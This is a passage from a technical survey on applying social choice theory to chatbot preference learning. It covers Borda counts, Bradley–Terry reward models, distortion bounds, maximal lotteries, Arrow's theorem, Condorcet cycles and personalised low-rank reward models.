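In an election, the list of candidates is fixed before anyone votes. A chatbot's developer instead samples answers for people to compare, and some kinds of answer come up more often than others. Shirali and colleagues therefore define an answer's Borda count more generally, as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative drawn from the sampled answers.

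In the example with 60 and 40 people, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A wins if C makes up less. The developer can therefore change the winner from A to B by generating more copies of C, even though everyone ranks C below B and C cannot win. Unlike sampling error, this effect doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

The threshold can be much lower. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, with two types of user, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two answers.

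Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. When all four answers were equally likely to be sampled as alternatives, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers changed which one had the highest Borda count.

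This example is limited evidence about chatbots. Respondents each picked one answer about their own plans and never compared the answers, so the utilities depend on a model of how people choose. The researchers also selected this question from many, although they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

Leaderboards have the same weakness. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has ranked chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the site showed new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. A chatbot's position could therefore depend partly on which opponents the site chose for it.

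### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can help their favourite by falsely ranking its strongest rival lower. In the example, B leads A by 140 to 120. If 21 of A's 60 supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 119 and A wins. C's count rises only to 61, so there is little risk here that the tactic makes C win. An annotator can do this by choosing C when shown B and C, without submitting a whole false ranking.

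Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that voters can manipulate any non-random voting rule with at least three possible winners, unless one voter dictates the result. But a developer needs to know which rule is in use to counter the manipulation. A developer who sees the comparisons as noisy measurements of quality will look for careless annotators and may miss a strategic one who always chooses C over B, because those choices look consistent.

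### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the utility lost under a voting rule by the rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. In the classic setting, where rankings contain no information about how strongly people feel, the Borda count has infinite distortion.

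Noisy answers make the problem less severe. Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β again means more consistent answers. Because people choose the better option more often when the gap is larger, win rates contain some information about intensity. If each person makes one comparison, the smallest distortion that any rule can guarantee with a large number of options is

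$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 9 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for everything else. The other 91 per cent have a utility of 0 for the special option and 0.04 for each of the others. Every comparison splits 50–50, so the special option can't be identified from the data. Yet its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 average of each other option. With many options, a rule can do little better than pick at random, so it will almost always miss the special one.

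The rule that achieves this bound is maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s. It gives each option a probability of being chosen, so that no other option or lottery beats this lottery on average. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each pick an option and score the margin by which it beats the other player's. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty, so A wins in the example with 60 and 40 people. Otherwise it usually picks at random between several options.

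Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to chatbots. It uses the win rates to train the chatbot towards an equilibrium strategy, instead of fitting a score for each answer.

The proof that maximal lotteries achieve the bound relies on the shape of the logistic curve. If ū(x) is the average utility of x, then

$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

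The curve's slope in the middle is ¼, and ℓ is its average slope between the middle and the largest possible gap. Let x be the maximal lottery and y the option with the highest average utility. The lottery doesn't lose to y, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore ū(y) is at most 1/(4ℓ) times ū(x), and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(β).

The Borda count only guarantees that its winner does well against the sampled alternatives, so the proof for Borda has to use these bounds twice, which gives an upper bound of D(β)².

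| β | Chance of choosing an option with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. Its exact value between β and β²/4 is unknown.

These figures apply when training can move a chatbot any distance from a reference model. Developers usually limit that distance, because a chatbot trained only to maximise its score may produce nonsense. Under this limit, the distortion of NLHF stays at D(β), but that of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

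A reward model may score answers by comparing them with alternatives that the chatbot will hardly ever give. With β = 5, suppose that 97 per cent of users have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while the other 3 per cent have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the rest. Then a wins about 71 per cent of its comparisons with b, and its average utility is more than six times as high. But b wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with c, slightly more than a's 3.2 per cent. If more than about 98 per cent of the sampled answers are like c, the reward model scores b above a. If the chatbot has to stay close to a reference model that almost never produces c, it will then learn to answer b.

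This case depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF's distortion can still grow exponentially when the two match. If a developer samples the two answers in each pair jointly rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β.

NLHF also has limitations. With two options, it picks the majority's favourite, as the Borda count does, so it would also drop the information about Pell Grants. Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity, meaning an option's probability can fall when somebody ranks it higher. Distortion describes the worst case, so the rule with lower distortion won't deliver higher average utility in every population.

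### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one option to another, a voting rule should rank it higher. This requirement, Pareto optimality, is so weak that every standard voting rule meets it, including the Borda count. But the Borda theorem assumes the model can give each option any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of an answer, which limits the rankings it can produce.

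In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied this in the linear model described earlier, using a linear reward model. They proved that fitting the weights by Bradley–Terry, or by minimising almost any other convex measure of error, can violate Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that this can happen with just four options.

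In another case based on the same idea, two thirds of users have a weight of 1 for length and 2 for formality, and the other third have a weight of −1 for length and 0 for formality. The fourth answer is very slightly shorter and more formal than the third, so everyone prefers it to the third.

| Answer | Length | Formality | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
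| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

The fitted weights are about 0.33 for length and 0.21 for formality, so answer 4 scores lower than answer 3, even though every user prefers answer 4. The model has only two weights to fit this comparison and all the others, on which users disagree. Ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the total error because the two answers are so close together. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget that goes to common comparisons and to answers that are far apart.

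In this example, the error barely affects users. It would also rarely matter with many annotators, because they seldom all agree. It matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a training method that uses such principles to guide comparisons. An answer that is both more helpful and less toxic than another could then get a lower reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations remain possible with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Changing the data can help: under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. Even then, it may fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking if there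 is one. The ordinary Borda count also fails this requirement. In the example with 60 and 40 people, majorities rank A > B > C, but Borda ranks B > A > C.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both requirements. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that a linear reward model can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of other options it beats head to head. The rule needs only the majority winner for each pair of options and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees, so a developer could estimate the inputs from a sample.

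This rule assumes that a linear model can reproduce every annotator's ranking, which may not be true of real annotators. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a correction to each option's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. The corrections can't be applied to new answers, so they also designed a version that makes the linear part as accurate as possible. On real data with several annotators, the linear part still violated some unanimous or majority preferences, but 16 per cent less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did.

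### Giving each camp its share

Borda, maximal lotteries and Copeland can all completely ignore a large minority. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, a chatbot trained by RLHF or NLHF without further constraints will always give the majority's answer. It will always give the other answer if two in every hundred people switch to it.

Kim and colleagues propose an alternative in which the chatbot gives each answer with some probability. They want these probabilities to satisfy two axioms as well as monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. Population-proportional alignment requires an answer's probability π to be at least a certain fraction α of the share w of people who rank it first:

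$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k}\ \ge\ \alpha>0$$

α can vary between populations, and a value of 1 means perfect proportionality. The other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. However its members misreport their preferences, the probability of their favourite can't exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore guarantee its favourite only if it is the whole population.

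Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer satisfies all four axioms. But that requires knowing everybody's first choice, which can't be determined from win rates. Kim and colleagues use the fact that the share of people who rank an option first can't be larger than its lowest win rate against any rival. Their method scales these lowest win rates to add up to 1.

With 60 people who rank A > B > C and 40 who rank B > C > A, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the method reproduces the shares of first choices exactly. It does less well in the example from the first section, where 45 people rank A first, 20 rank B first and 35 rank C first. The lowest win rates there are 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C, which scale to 33, 41 and 26 per cent. B gets about twice its share of first choices because many people rank it second, while A and C each get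 about 74 per cent of theirs.

The guarantee against manipulation is weak in the worst case, since a group with 20 per cent of the population might still raise its favourite's probability to as much as 60 per cent. The gains may be much smaller in practice. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Misreporting by one group raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under NLHF. They also tested a setting that gradually moves the method towards choosing the Condorcet winner, and a mild version of it kept the gain below 0.1 points.

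No method can both satisfy proportionality and always choose the Condorcet winner. In the film experiment, the RLHF and NLHF choices beat a randomly chosen film about 78 and 77 per cent of the time, but some groups' favourites had no chance of selection. The proportional method gave every group at least 49 per cent of its share, but its win rate was lower, at 60 per cent.

When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1, the benefits were less clear. For answers that differed in style, the worst-served group received 50 per cent of its share, up from 38 per cent under DPO. For answers that differed in the expertise they assumed, it received 14 per cent, up from only 13 per cent. The labelling was noisy, which may have hidden part of the effect.

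A lottery makes sense when a chatbot answers the same kind of question many times and users differ in taste, but less so for a single decision or when one group's favourite answer is dangerous to other people.

### Axioms or accuracy?

Collecting ratings instead of comparisons still involves choosing a rule. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average rating, whereas one trained to minimize absolute error learns the median. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 6 and 7 out of 10. If the third reviewer exaggerates and gives it 10, the average rises from 5 to 6, but the median stays at 6.

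*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) uses this property of the median. Reviewers score papers on criteria such as soundness and give an overall recommendation, and the method learns how the community turns the first into the second. The learned function can't fall when a criterion score rises. The paper considers a family of error measures and three axioms. Consensus means that if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the paper gets that recommendation. Efficiency means that a paper with uniformly better recommendations than another can't finish below it. Strategyproofness means that reviewers can't bring the results closer to their own views by misreporting those views. Minimising the sum of absolute errors satisfies all three axioms if every reviewer reads every paper and the criterion scores are objective. According to *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and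 Shah, 2026), it is the only measure in the family that does.

The result no longer holds when reviewers score the criteria differently. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) proves that every error measure in the family then violates all three axioms. For example, suppose two reviewers both recommend a high mark for paper b and a low mark for paper a. The first reviewer's criterion score for b is 2, and the second reviewer's criterion score for a is 3. A function that can't fall as the criterion score rises can't give a high mark for 2 and a low one for 3. Its marks have to fall in between, so b gets a lower mark than both reviewers recommended.

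Kitch and Shah drop the axioms and try to predict overall scores as accurately as possible. Their method also assumes only that higher criterion scores never lower the overall score, but it penalises departures from a simple weighted sum and uses held-out data to choose the size of the penalty. On hotel ratings, the part of the error that a better model could remove was up to 69 per cent smaller than with linear regression. Using reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they estimate that nearly 16 per cent of decisions would change if all reviewers weighed the criteria as the community does.

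Whether those decisions should change depends on why the reviewers differ. The statistical method, like the Bradley–Terry model, treats their disagreement as noise around one shared function. This is reasonable when there is an outcome to predict, such as whether a patient will fall ill. But if some reviewers value originality more than others for good reasons, the shared function is a compromise between them, and its accuracy can't show that the compromise is fair. Axioms address fairness more directly, but the peer-review results show that they may hold only under narrow conditions.

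### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

The Borda theorem could be considered good news. The Borda count is a respectable rule with a long history, and it takes account of whole rankings and never overrules a unanimous preference. Its choice of B over A in the example with 60 and 40 people is easy to defend. On the earlier scale from 0 for a last choice to 1 for a favourite, B has the higher average utility whenever a middle choice is worth more than one third. Someone who wants a compromise may well prefer B because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last.

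Comparison data also make Borda a natural choice. Scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, give a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda is the only scoring rule that can be calculated from win rates, apart from rules that always produce the same ranking.

The theorem doesn't show RLHF to be unreasonable, but that defense applies to elections with a fixed list of candidates, and RLHF has no such list. The developer's sampling determines how much each alternative counts, usually unintentionally. Hollender and Kraiczy cite a partial remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that adding near-copies of an answer doesn't distort the result. A practical reward model also only approximates the Borda count, so it may not guarantee Pareto optimality as the Borda count does.

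A developer who uses comparisons can still choose a rule other than Borda, since Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries also need only win rates. The developer could train a model to predict the win rate for any pair of answers, choose the voting rule afterwards, and change it later without collecting new comparisons.

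## When does disagreement leave a group without a preference to learn?

A group may have no consistent ranking of options, even if each of its members does. Fitting a reward model to the group's comparisons assumes that it has one, because a reward model ranks options. Suppose three equally large blocs rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox, leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes.

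A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these people's comparisons gives all three options the same utility. Its scores follow the Borda count, which is equal for all three because each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. The model therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, as it would for a group in which nobody cared about the outcome. More data brings the measured win rates closer to two thirds but leaves the scores equal.

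Exact ties are rare, but the problem remains when the blocs differ slightly in size. If they make up 35, 33 and 32 per cent of the group, A has the highest Borda count, with 102 points per 100 people against 101 for B and 97 for C. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would then always answer A, although 65 per cent of the group prefer C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Even without a cycle, fitting a Bradley–Terry model may not find such a function. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 people, the majorities rank A > B > C, but the fitted model puts B first.

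### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it places x at least as high as z.
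- Unanimity: if everybody prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

The three blocs give a short proof for rules that treat all blocs alike and all options alike, though Arrow didn't have to assume either condition. Because of independence, such a rule must treat every two-thirds majority the same way. If it ranks the majority's choice higher, the three blocs produce a cycle, and if it ranks the minority's choice higher, the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

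The remaining option is to call every two-thirds majority a tie, but this can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the blocs' rankings are A > B > C, A > C > B and B > A > C. Two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so A ties with B and B ties with C. A must then tie with C, although everybody prefers A to C.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship but can produce cycles. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), every rule with those three properties produces cycles for some profiles, which makes Arrow's theorem a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox.

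The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence, and so does a Bradley–Terry model. In the example with 60 and 40 people, B leads A by 140 points to 120. If B's 40 supporters move C from second place to last, A wins by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### When the rule sees only a sample

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use every voter's ranking, but a developer has only a sample. Qiu proved similar theorems for mechanisms that are given data on randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue. The data for each pair includes the person's ranking of the issue's possible outcomes, and the mechanism must then produce a collective ranking for every issue.

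A random sample can always mislead, so Qiu requires each condition to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows. The weaker theorem covers issues with at least three outcomes and mechanisms that can choose any combination of rankings. No such mechanism satisfies these three conditions for every population:

- Probabilistic Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers c to d, the mechanism doesn't choose a result that would become consistent with this preference just by swapping c and d.
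- Weak probabilistic independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two populations differ only in their views on one issue, and the same share of each prefers c to d, the mechanism puts c and d in the same order for both.
- Weak probabilistic convergence: unless the population is split exactly evenly between c and d, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

Non-dictatorship isn't on the list because the sampling guarantees it. The mechanism can't tell people apart, so if one minority could always impose its view, another of the same size could too, but both couldn't do so if they disagreed.

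The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single ranking. No pair of outcomes can be tied, so convergence makes the result practically certain once the sample is large enough. The mechanism then amounts to a rule for combining the blocs' rankings into a collective one, and Arrow's theorem applies. More data therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the blocs' rankings, even though it removes the sampling error.

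Qiu's stronger theorem covers mechanisms that can produce only some combinations of rankings, as may be true of a language model after training. With the independence and convergence conditions adapted to this setting, the impossibility still holds if, on at least one issue, the mechanism can put three outcomes in any order without changing anything else.

A jury has this freedom if it ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for a defendant whose case is unrelated to any other. The jury may lose some of this freedom if it must not punish a small theft more harshly than a large one. Losing this freedom doesn't guarantee that a mechanism can satisfy the conditions, because Qiu proved this only for some restricted sets of results.

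Yes-or-no issues avoid the problem because they have no third outcome. Qiu treats comparisons between chatbot answers as yes-or-no issues, but a reward model has to fit them into a ranking. With the three equal blocs, choosing the majority's answer for each pair matches people's preferences 67 per cent of the time. The best a ranking can do is 56 per cent, and three rankings tie at that level.

### Comparing utilities and drawing lots

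Arrow's rules use only rankings. If people's utilities are on a common scale, the group can rank options by average utility, and averages can't form a cycle. Suppose the members of the three blocs value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. All three options then average 0.5. If the bloc that ranks A first has preferences twice as strong, the averages are 0.83 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.5 for C.

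In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that the group and each of its members follow the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, though, and in the example the weights decide the winner. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare these strengths between people.

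Comparison data make this way out even harder, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the time people take to answer may provide some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are.

The group can also choose at random. With three equal blocs, a maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance, and no option beats this lottery on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for using such rules to train language models. But whichever option is drawn, two thirds of the group would have preferred one particular alternative to it.

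The lottery can also change abruptly with the make-up of the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three chatbots and two groups of users. English speakers prefer chatbot 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring 3 to 1, also by 80 to 20.

If 51 per cent of users speak English, chatbot 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. If 49 per cent do, chatbot 3 narrowly beats chatbot 1, and the lottery picks each of them about half the time. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a lottery that maximises its win rate in the group where it does worst. This makes the result less sensitive to the mix of users, but somebody has to decide which groups to consider.

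### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The remaining solution is to require the rule to work only for some profiles, such as those with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. People who disagree about how much to spend on parks, for example, may all prefer amounts closer to their own ideal.

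Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter and everyone to their left prefer it to any option further to the right, and the same argument works in the other direction.

With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle option last. The three blocs violate this condition whichever option is in the middle, because each option is some bloc's last choice.

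A designer can't make people's preferences single-peaked, but discussion may help. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the interview.

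For each issue, List and colleagues found the order of the options that made the most participants' preferences single-peaked, and recorded that share of participants. The measure can't be near zero, because some rankings fit any order. With k options and no ties in people's rankings, its minimum is

$$S_{\min}=\frac{2^{k-1}}{k!}$$

This is two thirds for three options, which is the value for the three blocs, and one third for four.

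After the weekend, the share had risen by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas. On three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it fell by about half a point on average, perhaps because people had already discussed them.

The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell by about 5 percentage points on average. But a discussion of power stations might teach people that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They could then agree on the order from coal to gas to wind while disagreeing about how much to pay for clean air.

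On the issues with suitable data, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. This fits the idea that learning caused the change, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The standard errors are also rough, because the best order of the options could change between the two interviews.

Discussion also changed the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues. A model that had accurately learned the participants' preferences before the weekend would often have been wrong about them afterwards.

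### How common are cycles?

The theoretical frequency of cycles depends on the assumptions about voters' rankings. If every possible combination of counts for the six rankings of three options is equally likely, a large electorate has a 1 in 16 chance of a cycle (*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, 2012), but real elections have cycles far less often.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into rankings. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in only one election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates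 (0.06 per cent) had a cycle.

Approximate single-peakedness explains much of this. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, but only about 5 per cent of respondents held the ranking that favours both reversals, which puts the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last. About 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

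Barbaro and Kurella also found that 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were Condorcet winners. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to preferences like these, with every pair compared equally often, would therefore usually rank the Condorcet winner first.

Other kinds of options don't line up so neatly. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide range of ranking data, including sports results. In 86 per cent of the cases, one option beat all others, and in another 8 per cent, some option at least tied with every rival. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to another, so there was a cycle. This happened in 35 per cent of the cases that ranked cities.

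Cycles may be more of a problem for chatbots because they can give many different answers. Liu and colleagues proved that if labellers' rankings are random draws from a broad class of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows, even with only three labellers. But a cycle among three nearly identical answers, or among three bad ones, does little harm. Liu and colleagues also proved that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely, which is more serious. However, people's real preferences may be much less random than their model assumes.

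The evidence from votes on whole chatbots is more reassuring. When Khalaf and colleagues combined LM Arena votes from speakers of different languages, the maximal lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no rival in the comparison beat it. There could still be cycles among lower-ranked chatbots, or among the possible answers to a particular question.

### Disagreement within groups

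A developer could try to avoid a cycle by learning a separate preference for each group. This would work for the three blocs if their members could be identified, since everyone in a bloc has the same ranking, but the members of a real demographic group don't all rank the options the same way.

Khalaf and colleagues found large differences between language groups. For the five pairs of chatbots on which the groups disagreed most, two different groups picked at random, with probability proportional to their votes, favoured different chatbots 42 to 47 per cent of the time. But groups can have different majorities even when most of the disagreement is within them. If one group prefers A to B by 60 to 40 and an equally large group prefers B to A by 60 to 40, group membership explains only 4 per cent of the variation in answers, and the other 96 per cent is between members of the same group.

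Real opinions can follow a similar pattern. In the survey data that Chen and colleagues used, political views explained only about a tenth of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, so most of the disagreement was among people with similar politics. Learning one preference per political group would hide most of that disagreement, and each group could have its own cycle.

Even one respondent's choices can reflect several rankings. A language model that makes the same comparisons repeatedly may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of the language model following different consistent rankings on different occasions. A statistical model that allows for several rankings can recover them from the combined choices. The same approach could in principle find blocs of people without demographic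 labels.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues that estimates a range of utilities for each answer, can reveal disagreement without information about who made each comparison. One version gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is then

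$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the actual comparisons as probable as possible. A second, categorical version gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the amount of disagreement in a dataset with a measure of explained variance:

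$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the average scores differ between answers, and the last term is the average spread of scores for a single answer. If the variance between answers is 4 and the average variance within them is 1, r² is 0.8. The remaining 20 per cent of the variance comes from hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model.

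They tested the measure on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from their jailbreak experiment. The models didn't know which criterion applied to each comparison.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since r² was lowest for the mixed data. But the same data gave quite different values in the two versions, so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers knew that the data combined two criteria that often conflict.

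This method can miss a majority cycle. The version that uses normal distributions predicts that, of any two answers, the one with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so its predicted majorities can't form a cycle. No choice of means and standard deviations can therefore reproduce all three majorities in the example with three equal blocs. A low r² can show that hidden context matters, but not that the majorities form a cycle.

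The categorical version can represent weaker cycles, as intransitive dice do. If A's score is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 56 per cent of the time. But scores drawn independently can't produce a cycle of two-thirds majorities, so a developer who suspects a cycle should check the win rates directly.

Halpern and colleagues note that, before training, many developers take a majority vote among the annotators of each comparison and discard the dissenting votes as noise. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous choice in the training data.

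### Disagreement or noise?

A low r² doesn't prove that people disagree, because hidden context includes carelessness as well as differences in values. Recording which answers came from the same person can help tell these apart. Suppose everyone in a group answers at random, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two thirds each time. This group has the same win rates as the three blocs. But if each person makes all three comparisons, a third of the random group will give cyclic answers, while nobody in the three blocs will.

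Noise can also produce a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. In simulations from *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), adding random errors to votes often created a cycle. With ten candidates, cycles almost disappeared once samples reached 10,000 voters. A real cycle would instead become clearer with more data.

Barbaro and Kurella checked for sampling error by drawing 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from each election's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample contained a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. For the Peruvian presidential election, 74 per cent of the samples gave a consistent ranking even before weighting, so the apparent cycle was weak evidence of a real one. Resampling can't correct an unrepresentative survey, however, and in Peru weighting removed the cycle.

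A response distribution is easier to learn than a collective ranking because it doesn't require the group to agree on anything. If members of the three blocs name their favourite option, a third choose each one, and each share can be estimated from a random sample of 1,000 people with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Win rates and the shares of people who hold each ranking can also be estimated from a sample, given enough answers per person. Methods such as GPO can therefore predict a group's answers even if its majorities form a cycle, but anyone who uses those predictions still has to pick a rule for choosing one option for the whole group.

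## What changes if each member's preferences are predicted and then put to a vote?

A developer can learn each member's preferences separately instead of fitting one score for the whole group, then predict how each member would rank the options and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Researchers call this virtual democracy. The separate rankings preserve disagreement between members until the vote, and the developer has to choose the rule that settles it. For chatbots, this requires learning a person's preferences from very few answers, because hardly anyone will make the thousands of comparisons an ordinary reward model needs.

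### Fitting one person's reward model

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt a technique from recommender systems, which they call low-rank reward modelling. They assume that everybody's reward function is a mixture of the same K basis functions. One of these might score answers for detail and another for friendliness, although nobody chooses them in advance. If R_k(y) is the score that basis function k gives to answer y, person i's utility is

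$$u_i(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}R_k(y),\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik}=1$$

Training finds the basis functions and the training users' weights together, by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons. The basis functions then stay fixed, and a new person needs only K weights. The method chooses the weights w that maximise the likelihood of the new person's own comparisons:

$$L(w)=\prod_{(c,r)}\sigma\big(w\cdot[R(c)-R(r)]\big)$$

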